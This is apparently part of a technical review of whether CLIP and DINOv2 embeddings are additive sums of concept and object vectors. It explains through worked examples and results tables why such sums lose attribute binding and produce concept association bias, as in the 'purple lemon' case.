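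The same paper includes a small experiment on where this structure comes from. They trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters to predict a third symbol from two others, each with ten possible values, and followed the size of the interaction terms during training. The three versions of the data differed in how the symbols were related:

| Data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
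| Factors match the two input symbols and are independent given the third | Roughly additive | Additive |
| Same factors, but scrambled so that neither matches an input symbol | Not additive | Additive |
| No independent factors | Roughly additive | Not additive |

Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney used independence given the predicted symbol to explain why word2vec's vectors add. In the second version, the network received pairs of symbols that encoded the factors arbitrarily, so the additivity had to come from learning the predictions rather than from shared symbols. The third version shows that additivity present at the start can be lost.

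CLIP's baseline of 39% to 56% can't be subtracted from the trained score as a fixed contribution, because training can also remove additive structure that does not suit the data. CLIP became more additive, which suggests that the structure helped with its training task, or at least did not interfere with it. But the experiment used artificial symbols and one small network. CLIP's captions about red cubes also resemble the experiment's first version, where the structure matches the words from the start, so the final result alone cannot show what training added. Sets such as "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", which have no words in common, are closer to the second version and better test whether CLIP has learned additive structure in meaning.

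## Do image embeddings have the same additive structure?

CLIP's image embeddings are partly additive. In computer-generated scenes, the vectors of the objects add up to most of the scene's embedding, but sums of separate vectors for individual concepts fit image embeddings less well than they fit caption embeddings. In photographs, the additive structure appears only after averaging the embeddings of several pictures of the same combination of concepts.

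### Why images are harder than captions

The ideal-word method needs an embedding for every combination of factor values. This is easy for text, because anyone can write "a blue dog", but photographs exist for only some combinations. In MIT-States, fewer than 5% of the 28,175 possible adjective-object pairs have training pictures.

Photographs also show more than their labels mention. A picture of a red car may include a driver, a road and a blue sky, and the encoder embeds these too. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *Not Only Text*, reduced the effect of this extra content by averaging over pictures. They took pictures of two kinds of bird on two kinds of background and plotted the four combinations in a plane. As they raised the number of pictures per combination from one to 30, the four points came to form a rough parallelogram.

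However, the plot is weak evidence of additivity. Four points can spread in three directions, one for each factor and one for the interaction term. A projection onto the two largest directions will mostly hide the interaction term if it is smaller than the other two. In the invented example with coloured shapes, the projection would remove the coordinate for the pairing and leave a perfect parallelogram.

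### Adding vectors on a sphere

CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so the embeddings lie on a sphere, and sums of them generally do not. Berasi and colleagues therefore do the addition in a flat space that touches the sphere at a central point $\mu$. This is the point with the smallest total squared angle to the embeddings. They turn each embedding $u$ into a vector in the flat space,

$$
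\mathrm{Log}_\mu(u)=\theta\,\frac{u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu}{\lVert u-(\mu\cdot u)\mu\rVert},\qquad \theta=\arccos(u\cdot\mu),
$$

which points from $\mu$ towards $u$ and is as long as the angle between them. The vector for red is the average over all red things, as before. To return a sum $v$ to the sphere, they compute

$$
\mathrm{Exp}_\mu(v)=\cos\lVert v\rVert\,\mu+\sin\lVert v\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.
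$$

If the four invented captions are scaled to length one, their central point is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the red cube lies 55 degrees away from it. The red cube's flat vector is (0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.20, 0). Averaging the flat vectors gives (0, 0.67, 0, 0, 0) for red and (0, 0, 0.67, 0, 0) for cube. Mapping their sum back to the sphere gives (0.59, 0.57, 0.57, 0, 0), while the red cube's true embedding is (0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0.17, 0). The curved method therefore drops the pairing coordinate, just as ordinary addition does.

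The central point is certain to be unique only if all the embeddings lie within 90 degrees of some common point. The supplement to *Not Only Text* (2025) confirms that each collection meets this condition. The widest spread was in MIT-States, where one image lay about 80 degrees from the average direction.

To reduce the extra content, Berasi and colleagues average the flat vectors of all pictures of a combination, giving more weight to pictures that CLIP scores as a better match for the combination's caption. The weighting made little difference. With equal weights, the method's overall classification score fell from 13.9 to 13.6 on UT Zappos and from 8.6 to 8.2 on MIT-States.

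When some adjective-object pairs have no pictures, Berasi and colleagues average over the pairs that do. As long as every adjective and every object appears in at least one of those pairs, adding an adjective's vector to an object's gives an embedding for any pair, including those without pictures. But an adjective's vector can pick up features of the objects it happened to appear with. In images generated from these sums, "inflated" tended to produce round objects, and "boat" added water, even in a desert.

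### Recognising unseen combinations

Berasi and colleagues used these sums to classify test pictures by attribute and object, including pairs absent from the training pictures. In the table, "unseen" is the best accuracy on those absent pairs when the candidates are limited to pairs that occur in the collection. "Overall" summarises the trade-off between accuracy on seen and unseen pairs as the scoring shifts from favouring one to the other.

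| Vectors for the pairs | UT Zappos unseen | UT Zappos overall | MIT-States unseen | MIT-States overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions | 45.7% | 4.4 | 45.3% | 11.1 |
| Text sums, on the sphere | 48.2% | 6.4 | 45.2% | 10.0 |
| Image sums, flat | 32.1% | 0.9 | 20.9% | 2.0 |
| Image sums, on the sphere | 55.9% | 13.9 | 36.1% | 8.6 |

The image sums recognised many pairs that were not used to compute them, which is direct evidence of additive structure. Their lead over captions on UT Zappos is less informative, because the sums use about 23,000 labelled pictures of shoes and the captions use none. With SigLIP, whose captions work much better on this collection, the lead almost disappears (68.7% against 68.1%). On MIT-States, SigLIP's image sums reached 40.8% and its captions 58.1%. Berasi and colleagues attribute the weaker MIT-States results to noisy labels and to having fewer pictures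 to average, about 120 per object compared with 1,900 on UT Zappos.

They conclude from the poor results of the flat sums that image embeddings are not close to additive in the ordinary sense. But the flat sums, as they define them, also differ in length, and a longer vector can have a larger dot product without pointing in a better direction. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the gap is due to curvature.

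The method also did well on the bird and celebrity pictures that Trager and colleagues had used to test whether ideal words remove unwanted associations:

| Method | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds average | CelebA worst group | CelebA average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions | 44.4% | 84.3% | 74.4% | 86.9% |
| Linear probe | 65.4% | 97.7% | 30.4% | 94.6% |
| FairerCLIP | 86.0% | 92.2% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
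| Image averages, on the sphere | 86.4% | 91.5% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

In the worst group, the image averages matched or slightly beat FairerCLIP, a method designed to remove such associations. Using a quarter of the training pictures lowered their accuracy there by less than one percentage point. The averages work because the vector for blond hair gives blond men and blond women equal weight, however few pictures of blond men there are. The linear probe, trained on the unbalanced pictures, picked up the association. As with ideal words, this result is weaker evidence of additivity than the classification of unseen pairs.

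### How many combinations must an encoder see?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks from scratch to find out when additive structure appears. They chose two factors with $n$ values each, such as colour and shape, and trained the network on only $k$ combinations for each value. Each picture showed a single object and also varied in unlabelled ways, such as position. The network, a ResNet-50, had to identify the value of each factor and was tested on the combinations it had never seen. They picked the best version of each network by its test accuracy, which favours the networks.

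When each factor had three values and each value appeared in two combinations, accuracy was near 100% on combinations seen in training. On new combinations of coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78%. More pictures of the same combinations did not help much. When each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on new combinations, even with four times as many pictures. That case is extreme, because if everything red is a cube and every cube is red, the network cannot learn from any number of pictures which label refers to the colour.

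Showing more of the combinations did help:

| Share of combinations seen | What the features contain | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | A probe reads the factors with under 80% accuracy | Chance |
| 25% to 75% | A probe reads the factors perfectly, and additivity begins to appear | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | R² above 0.8, with the two factors nearly at right angles | Above 90% on most collections |

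A probe could therefore decode both factors from the features well before the features became additive. The right angles are consistent with the later theorem of Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026).

The 2025 study also includes a proof that two combinations per value are enough if the features are already additive and the factor vectors are sufficiently independent. The embedding of an unseen blue cube, for example, follows from three others:

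$$
u_{\text{blue cube}}=u_{\text{blue sphere}}-u_{\text{red sphere}}+u_{\text{red cube}}.
$$

In a larger grid, such steps can be chained together, provided that the observed combinations link all the values.

Uselis and colleagues used this result to test pretrained encoders. They estimated the factor vectors from two combinations per value, then classified pictures of the remaining combinations. On every collection, the best encoder exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one factor, but none was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without captions, did best on shape, size and orientation. They did not report R² for the pretrained encoders, because these encoders represent more than the two factors.

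They suggest that web data covers too few combinations to produce fully additive features, since "tiny seat" and "melted apple" appear rarely or never even in LAION-400M. But the 75% threshold comes from networks trained on two factors at a time and may not apply to an encoder that learns thousands of concepts at once.

### CLIP and DINOv2

In their 2026 study of binding, Uselis and colleagues report R² values for both encoders on scenes with two objects. PUG:SPARE and CLEVR contain computer-generated scenes, and CLEVR-2D is a two-dimensional counterpart of CLEVR. As in the caption table, the second value in each pair uses a separate vector for each of an object's two positions.

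| Scenes from objects | Untrained | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUG:SPARE | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.86 |
| CLEVR-2D | | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.79 |
| CLEVR | | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.88 |

DINOv2's embeddings are slightly more additive than CLIP's on all three collections, but CLIP is better at finding the right scene from the sum of its object vectors. On PUG:SPARE, CLIP scores 93% on this test, DINOv2 86%, and the untrained network 25%. Uselis and colleagues found the same object-level structure in scenes with three objects, some partly hidden, and in realistic pictures from an image generator.

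Sums of concept vectors fit CLIP's image embeddings less well than its text embeddings. On PUG:SPARE, they account for 0.30 of the variance in CLIP's image embeddings when the vectors leave out position and 0.71 when they include it, compared with 0.14 and 0.34 for an untrained network. For CLIP's text embeddings, the values are 0.83 and 0.84. Only the vectors without positions describe a bag of concepts, so CLIP's image embeddings seem much less like bags of concepts than its text embeddings do. The value of 0.30 may be too low, because Uselis and colleagues estimated the vectors by averaging, which is certain to give the best fit only when the set of scenes is complete and balanced.

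The DINOv2 results count against Abbasi and colleagues' suggestion that the structure of image embeddings comes from language. DINOv2 was trained without captions, yet its scene embeddings are at least as close to sums of object embeddings as CLIP's are. A simpler explanation is that two objects occupy different parts of the picture, and an encoder that pools information from all parts into one vector will tend to add up their contributions. The untrained network's R² of about 0.5 shows that some of this happens without learning.

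Language could still affect how colour and shape combine within an object, which is closer to what Abbasi and colleagues measured. CLIP's better results on colours fit this idea, because captions often name colours. But DINO-type training teaches an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same picture, often with changed colours, so DINOv2 may have learned to encode less information about colour.

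### Binding between patches

Before a Vision Transformer produces a single vector, it has one for each patch of the picture. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether these vectors reveal which patches belong to the same object. Their best probe takes the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that they do as

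$$
p(\text{same object})=\sigma\!\left(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b\right),
$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the matrices and $b$. Multiplying the two patches' vectors is essential. Suppose some coordinate is 1 for patches of one car and −1 for patches of another. The product of two patches' values is 1 within a car and −1 across cars. Their sum is 2 or −2 within a car and 0 across cars, so no single threshold on the sum separates the two cases. A linear probe, which can only add, did much worse.

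The test used ADE20K, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The table compares models of the same size, with depth running from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last:

| Encoder | Trained on | Accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Altered copies of pictures | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Supervised | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.13 |
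| Always answering "different" | | 72.6% | |

The signal is clear in CLIP, but it is weaker than in DINOv2 and strongest well before the last layer. Li and colleagues traced the signal through DINOv2's layers using a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car and a red boat. The middle layers separated the individual objects, but the later ones increasingly grouped all three cars together. DINOv2 also seems to use the signal. When Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the patch vectors that carries it, a measure of how well a classifier could outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%.

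Grouping patches is only a step towards binding attributes. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) finds that in both DINO and CLIP, two patches of the same object are less likely to register as belonging together the further apart they are, which makes the grouping signal weaker for large objects.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures binding more directly, as the information a representation contains about which combinations of features make up the objects in an image. It estimates this information with probes, so apart from sampling error, the estimates can be too low but not too high. Across several pretrained Vision Transformers, the patch vectors together contained almost all of the information. The probes recovered less than half of it from the summary token, which is the vector CLIP's Vision Transformers use to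 compute the image embedding.

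## Why can a sum of vectors lose track of which attribute belongs to which object?

A sum loses track of which colour belongs to which shape if it adds a separate vector for each colour and each shape. A red cube and a blue sphere then give the same total as a blue cube and a red sphere. Adding one vector per object keeps the pairing, as long as the vector for "red cube" isn't just the sum of the vectors for red and cube. CLIP's embeddings are mostly, but not entirely, sums of concept vectors. A probe can use the remainder to identify the objects, so additivity alone does not explain why CLIP confuses them.

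### Adding concepts and adding objects

Suppose that the embedding of a two-object caption is exactly the sum of its concept vectors. Then "a red cube and a blue sphere" and its swapped version have the same embedding:

$$
(u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{cube}})+(u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{sphere}})=(u_{\text{blue}}+u_{\text{cube}})+(u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{sphere}}).
$$

Every image therefore has the same similarity to both captions. Scaling the embeddings to length one does not change this. A more powerful probe could not distinguish the captions either, because it would receive the same input for both. If image embeddings are sums of this kind, the two scenes also have the same embedding, so any caption is equally similar to both.

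*Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) made this argument before CLIP existed. It describes a system with one feature for each shape and one for each position. A square above a triangle activates the same four features as a triangle above a square. One way to distinguish them is to have a separate feature for each combination of shape and position. Kang and colleagues prove a similar result for CLIP from assumptions about which similarities an ideal model should have. In their proof, an attribute shifts the embeddings of both objects by the same multiple of its text embedding, so the result also relies on attributes and objects combining additively.

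Now suppose that the caption's embedding is the sum of two object vectors, and that these need not be sums of concepts. The difference between the correct and the swapped caption is

$$
(u_{\text{red cube}}+u_{\text{blue sphere}})-(u_{\text{blue cube}}+u_{\text{red sphere}}).
$$

This is four times the interaction term of "red cube", calculated from these four objects. The mean and the ideal words cancel, and so would the vector of any third object that both captions mention. In the invented example with coloured shapes, the sums are:

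| Caption | Sum of object vectors | Without the interaction terms |
|---|---|---|
| a red cube and a blue sphere | (2, 0, 0, 0.6, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| a blue cube and a red sphere | (2, 0, 0, −0.6, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The two caption embeddings differ by (0, 0, 0, 1.2, 0), where the 1.2 in the pairing coordinate is four times 0.3. Their cosine similarity is 3.64/4.36, or about 0.835, and they would be identical without the interaction terms.

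A high cosine between a caption and its swapped version doesn't prove that the pairing is gone, because whatever all captions share raises it.

A linear probe can read whole objects from such a sum. In the example, a probe for "red cube" can use the weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.83, 0), which give 1 for a red cube and 0 for each of the other three objects. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the probe gives 1 for the correct caption and 0 for the swapped one. A smaller interaction term requires a larger weight. If the term were 0.03 instead of 0.3, its weight would have to be 8.3 instead of 0.83, and the probe would amplify noise in that coordinate ten times as much.

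The pairing is therefore lost here when the concept vectors within each object are added, not when the object vectors are added together. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* makes the same point with a little star and a big star. Adding the vector for "star" to itself only doubles it, but first multiplying each star's vector by a vector for its size gives two distinct vectors, which can then be added without losing either.

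### Word position

A text encoder might give more weight to the object that a caption mentions first. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that putting copies of "This is a photo." before a caption makes several CLIP-type models worse at retrieval, so early words seem to count for more. Unequal weights make a caption and its swapped version different even if the encoder only adds concepts. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no interaction terms, the invented vectors give:

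| Caption | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| a red cube and a blue sphere | (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| a blue sphere and a red cube | (1, −0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) |
| a blue cube and a red sphere | (1, −0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| a red sphere and a blue cube | (1, 0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) |

For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the first two captions are true and the last two are false. The true captions average to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so do the false ones. CLIP's score is a dot product, and the four vectors have the same length, so for any image the two pairs have the same average score, and the true captions can't both score higher than both false ones.

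These vectors contain the pairing. The product of the second and third coordinates is positive for the true captions and negative for the false ones, so a probe that multiplies coordinates could recover the pairing, but a dot product with a fixed vector can't. The same argument applies, apart from differences in length, if the encoder has a separate vector for each concept in each position. Across both orders of mention, every concept appears once in each position, however the colours and shapes are paired. So even when the encoder represents position, it still needs an interaction term to identify the objects using cosine similarity.

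### Relations

Relations need a further distinction, because "a cube behind a sphere" and "a sphere behind a cube" mention the same objects. Adding a vector for each object and one for "behind" gives the same total for both captions, even if the object vectors contain interaction terms for colour and shape. The vector for each participant must also depend on its role. If the roles are "back" and "front", the difference between the captions is

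$$
(u_{\text{cube, back}}+u_{\text{sphere, front}})-(u_{\text{sphere, back}}+u_{\text{cube, front}}).
$$

This difference has the same form as the one for swapped colours, with the role in place of the colour. It is zero if the vector for a cube at the back is just a cube vector plus a vector for being at the back. Tensor products avoid a zero difference by multiplying each object's vector by a role vector before adding. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the objects can be recovered from the sum if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

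Some evidence suggests that CLIP's text embeddings depend on roles or word order. *Lang3DSG* (2023) plots the embeddings of 19,683 captions of the form "A scene of a [subject] is [predicate] a [object]", which combine 27 kinds of thing in each role with 27 predicates. The captions cluster mostly by subject and only somewhat by object. If roles made no difference, the captions should cluster similarly by both. However, the subject also comes first in every caption, so the difference could come from its role, its position, or both. An encoder that gives more weight to the first object would emphasise the sphere in "a sphere in front of a cube" but the cube in "a cube behind a sphere", although both captions describe the same scene. The plotting method also distorts distances, so the plot is weak evidence of how strongly the embeddings depend on roles.

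### Replacing one object in an embedding

If image embeddings are also sums of object vectors, the edits that Uselis and colleagues made to caption embeddings, subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, should work for pictures too. The new object differed from the old one in one concept, such as colour. In the invented example, turning the red cube into a blue one gives

$$
(2,0,0,0.6,0)-(1,1,1,0.3,0)+(1,-1,1,-0.3,0)=(2,-2,0,0,0),
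$$

which is the sum for a blue cube and a blue sphere.

Each object's vector is an average over scenes, so it also includes the average contribution of the objects that appear with it. This does no harm, because that contribution is about the same for the old and new objects, so it cancels in the edit.

As with captions, the edited embedding usually had the intended scene as its nearest neighbour when the original objects had no concept in common. The table also shows what happened when they shared a colour or a shape, and how often a linear probe recovered the intended content from the edited embedding in that case:

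| Pictures | Encoder | Nothing shared, retrieval | Concept shared, retrieval | Concept shared, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 38% | 77% |
| CLEVR | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 10% | 80% |
| CLEVR | DINOv2 | 89% | 30% | 95% |
| CLEVR-2D | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 99% | 14% | 68% |
| CLEVR-2D | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 95% | 13% | 72% |
| CLEVR-2D | DINOv2 | 97% | 14% | 87% |

The high scores in the first column of results are evidence that the embeddings contain more than a list of concepts. The 576 CLEVR scenes include every pairing of the 24 objects, so the candidates include both the intended scene and its swapped version. An embedding that recorded only which concepts are present could not distinguish the two better than chance.

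Vectors estimated from pictures of a single object worked almost as well on CLEVR, with 97% retrieval for the smaller CLIP model, so an object seems to contribute nearly the same vector whether it is alone or next to something else. On PUG:SPARE, which shows coloured animals in more realistic scenes, retrieval was lower, at 86% for the smaller model and 58% for the larger one. Using a separate vector for each of an object's two positions raised these figures to 94% and 74%.

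The edit works less well when objects share a concept, which shows that the sums are only approximate. If they were exact sums of fixed object vectors, the edit would work just as well in a scene with a red cube and a red sphere. Uselis and colleagues found that applying only part of the edit often worked better in these cases. This fits their suggestion that the contributions of similar objects overlap, since subtracting an object's full vector would then remove too much. But swapping colours or shapes in these scenes leaves the same two objects. The sums are much more accurate for scenes that a swap does change.

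All these edits stay within one encoder. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used sums of object vectors to search for images. They embedded a phrase for each object separately, such as "large red rubber sphere", and averaged the results into one query. A correct image appeared among the first ten for 9.4% of these queries, compared with 23.0% when CLIP embedded the whole description.

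### Removing concepts or objects

After concept vectors were subtracted from CLIP's text embeddings, linear probes could still recognise objects but could rarely recognise single concepts. Uselis and colleagues ran the same test on images, and also tried subtracting object vectors instead of concept vectors. A scene counted as correct only if everything present scored higher than everything absent.

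| Encoder | Subtracted vectors | Text, concepts | Text, objects | Images, concepts | Images, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 100% | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| CLIP | Concepts | 6% | 99% | 5% | 85% |
| CLIP | Objects | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| CLIP | Wrong concepts | 92% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| CLIP | Wrong objects | 96% | 100% | 86% | 92% |
| Untrained | None | 94% | 60% | 76% | 71% |
| Untrained | Concepts | 2% | 26% | 6% | 66% |
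| Untrained | Objects | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Untrained | Wrong concepts | 87% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Untrained | Wrong objects | 83% | 93% | 78% | 88% |

Subtracting the object vectors removes both kinds of information, as expected if these vectors contain the concepts and their pairing. Subtracting the concept vectors leaves most of the object information for both images and text, as expected if the interaction terms contain it. Colour can still be inferred from this object information, since a scene that contains a red cube contains something red.

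The rows with wrong vectors are controls that test whether subtracting any similar vector would do the same damage. Uselis and colleagues shuffled the labels once, so they might, for example, always subtract the vector for a green cylinder from scenes with a red cube. Subtracting the wrong vectors mostly did little harm, so the large drops come from removing the right ones.

However, these controls can also add information. Shuffling the object labels raised object recognition in the untrained text encoder from 60% to 93%, because the subtracted vector depends on the true object and so acts as an extra label for it. This problem does not undermine the main result for concept vectors. With one vector per concept, the subtracted sum is the same for a scene and its swapped version, so subtracting it adds no information about which colour belongs to which shape.

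Reading objects from an embedding is weak evidence of learned binding, because a probe can often do it even when the encoder is untrained. When the image encoder had random weights, a probe still recognised the objects in 71% of scenes, and in 66% after the concepts were subtracted. The encoder's non-linear layers produce some interaction terms by accident. Training raised object recognition in images to 96%.

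CLIP gives a caption a different embedding when its attributes are swapped between objects, and a linear probe can use the difference. If the embeddings were exact sums of concepts, both captions would have the same embedding, and additivity would fully explain CLIP's failure on swapped captions. Because the embeddings are not exact sums, we must also explain why the difference has so little effect on the similarity between images and captions.

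### Realistic and crowded scenes

Most of this evidence comes from artificial scenes. Uselis and colleagues' method needs images of every combination of objects and attributes, and they know of no collection of real photographs that contains them all. As a partial substitute, they used an image generator to make 625 product photographs of two objects with printed patterns, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. The sum of two object vectors was closest to the right picture in 54% of cases, compared with 0.16% for random guessing.

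They also limited the choice to four pictures: the right one, one with the same concepts combined differently, and two random ones. The sum matched the right picture 81% of the time. A sum with no information about the pairing could still rule out the random pictures, but it would match the right one of the other two only about half the time. The object vectors therefore seem to keep some information about the pairing in more realistic pictures too.

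Adding objects makes the sums less accurate. In CLEVR scenes with three objects, the right scene was nearest to the sum in 76% of cases, and in 65% when objects partly hid one another. Linear probes still recognised the contents of 93% and 91% of these scenes, respectively.

Huang and colleagues used pictures with 18 coloured shapes each. They measured how much information DINOv2's summary token contained about the objects, beyond what could be inferred from which colours and shapes were present. Linear probes recovered 0.8% of this information, and probes that could multiply coordinates recovered 37.9%. A linear probe could recover all of it if the token were an exact sum of linearly independent object vectors. The result is for DINOv2, not CLIP, but it suggests that a simple sum of object vectors describes crowded scenes poorly.

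## Why does CLIP call a lemon purple when it lies next to an eggplant?

CLIP seems to call the lemon purple because "purple" matches the eggplant, which the caption does not mention. "Lemon" already suggests yellow, so "yellow lemon" matches only the lemon, while "purple lemon" partly matches both objects. *When are Lemons Purple?* (Yamada, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposed this explanation and named the tendency "concept association bias".

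### The lemon experiment

Yamada and colleagues took photographs of 13 kinds of fruit and vegetable on white backgrounds and placed two different kinds side by side to make 494 pictures. CLIP chose among five captions that completed "In this picture, the color of the lemon is ..." with red, yellow, purple, green or orange. For pictures with one object, the captions used "the object" instead of its name.

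| Pictures | Right colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
| One object, natural colours | 92.9% | |
| Two objects, natural colours | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| Two objects, unnatural colours | 43.6% | 51.7% |

With two naturally coloured objects, CLIP almost never picked the right colour, though guessing among the five colours would be right 20% of the time. Nearly all its errors were the colour of the other object. For the eggplant next to the lemon, it picked "yellow". It also scored "purple lemon" above "yellow lemon" when those were the only two options.

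These figures are for a CLIP model with a large ResNet as its image encoder. Across nine image encoders of different sizes, accuracy with two objects ranged from 1% to 12%. Placing one object above the other, or making one larger, made almost no difference. The bias also persisted when the sentence was reworded, even if the result was meaningless, as in "The color of purple is lemon". It remained when the sentence said that the lemon was *not* the given colour, so the negation seems to have had little effect on the text encoder's output.

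Yamada and colleagues tested CLIP on ordinary photographs using the colour questions from VQA-v2, a standard collection of questions about pictures. In one example, CLIP answered that a banana shown with black-and-white portraits was black. They inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes by hand and attributed about half to the bias. That share is a rough estimate, because in a photograph with many colours, a wrong answer will often match another object by chance. *How Vision-Language Tasks Benefit from Large Pre-trained Models* (2024) warns that the bias can affect systems that write captions or answer questions by filling a blank with the word that CLIP scores highest.

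### How an additive score can favour the wrong colour

The picture contains four concepts: lemon, yellow, eggplant and purple. Yamada and colleagues propose that the word "lemon" accounts for both the lemon and its yellow colour, which leaves the eggplant and its purple colour unexplained. Of the five possible colours, "purple" accounts for most of what is left, so CLIP chooses it.

An example with invented similarities shows how this could happen. Give each of the four words a vector of length one. Let "lemon" and "yellow" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and "eggplant" and "purple" likewise, with 0 for every other pair. The image embedding is the sum of all four vectors, scaled to length one, so each word has a similarity of $1.6/\sqrt{6.4}=0.632$ with the picture. A caption's embedding is the sum of its two words, also scaled to length one. The scores are then

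$$
\text{yellow lemon: }\frac{0.632+0.632}{\sqrt{3.2}}=0.71,
\qquad
\text{purple lemon: }\frac{0.632+0.632}{\sqrt{2}}=0.89 .
$$

The numerators are equal because the picture contains yellow and purple to the same degree, so the scores differ only because of the denominators, which are the lengths of the sums before scaling. "Lemon" and "yellow" point partly in the same direction, so their sum is longer and scaling reduces it more. By the same calculation, "yellow eggplant" scores 0.89 and "purple eggplant" scores 0.71.

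Without the scaling, this kind of sum could not explain why CLIP's answer changes with the object. "Lemon" would add the same amount to the scores of both captions, and so would "eggplant", so the same colour would win for either object.

If the cosine between an object and its usual colour is $a$ instead of 0.6, the correct caption still scores 0.71, but the wrong one scores $\sqrt{(1+a)/2}$. The wrong caption scores 0.77 when $a=0.2$ and ties with the correct one when $a=0$. The error therefore grows as the object and its usual colour become more strongly associated.

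Two findings fit this account. When Yamada and colleagues added the names of the fruits and vegetables to the possible completions, CLIP tended to choose a name instead of a colour, as expected if "purple" is only a substitute for the missing word "eggplant". *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) found that image encoders also associate objects with colours, since their representations contained information about an object's usual colour even when the pictures were grey.

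### Unnatural colours and weaker associations

If the bias depends on lemons usually being yellow, it should disappear for a red lemon next to a green eggplant. In the invented example, "red lemon" and "green lemon" would both score 0.71. Yamada and colleagues tested this with pictures of fruits and vegetables in unusual colours, made by an image generator and checked by hand. CLIP gave the right colour for a single object about 80% of the time. With two objects, its answer was nearly always one of the two colours in the picture, but it was the right one less than half the time. Recoloured versions of the original photographs gave similar results, so the use of generated pictures alone does not explain the change.

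They also varied the strength of the association using ConceptNet, a database of related words that gives each relation a weight. For eight objects, such as a car, a cat and a computer, they took the five words most strongly related to each and ranked them by weight. For "cat" the words were "feline", "animal", "pet", "kitten" and "dog". CLIP then had to match each object in a two-object scene with its own related word, choosing among the eight words of the same rank. The bias tended to shrink as the association weakened, but the trend was noisy. One reason may be that ConceptNet's weights don't necessarily match the similarities between CLIP's own embeddings.

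CLIP showed the same bias when the attribute was a part instead of a colour. For 356 computer-generated scenes, it had to complete sentences such as "In this picture, the plant has ..." with one of eight parts, including leaves, a lens and wheels. It tended to choose the part that belonged to the other object.

### Chance errors and systematic errors

CLIP does little better than guessing on swapped captions, getting between 50% and 56% right in tests by Koishigarina and colleagues. Its 1.1% accuracy on the lemon task is a different kind of failure, because there it reliably picks the wrong answer.

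An additive model can produce both results. Swapped captions get the same score because they contain the same words. "Yellow lemon" and "purple lemon" contain different words and omit different parts of the image, so their scores can differ even though the model has no information about which object is yellow.

Reversing CLIP's answers would give 93% accuracy on the natural pictures, but this would not show that CLIP binds colours to objects, because the reversed answers would depend on what colour lemons usually are. On pictures with unnatural colours, the reversed answers would be right only about half the time.

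### Models trained with other losses

To compare models, Yamada and colleagues defined a bias score,

$$
\frac{\text{accuracy for the other object's colour}-\text{accuracy for the right colour}+1}{2},
$$

which is 1 if a model always names the other object's colour, 0 if it is always right, and 0.5 if it does both equally often. Besides comparing separate embeddings or judging whether a picture and caption match by processing them together, BLIP and its successor BLIP-2 can predict the words of a caption one after another. OFA, another model of pictures and text, learns only by predicting sequences in this last way.

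| Model and method | Right colour | Other object's colour | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% | 0.96 |
| BLIP, separate embeddings | 8.6% | 87.9% | 0.90 |
| BLIP, matching | 12.3% | 84.1% | 0.86 |
| BLIP-2, separate embeddings | 13.8% | 84.0% | 0.85 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 33.0% | 62.7% | 0.65 |
| BLIP-2, captioning | 35.9% | 55.8% | 0.60 |
| BLIP, captioning | 43.8% | 47.1% | 0.52 |
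| BLIP-2 with a large language model | 60.4% | 37.7% | 0.39 |
| OFA | 85.5% | 7.8% | 0.11 |

The ranking does not isolate the effect of the loss, because matching and captioning also let the words interact with separate parts of the picture. OFA also differs from the others in its architecture and training data.

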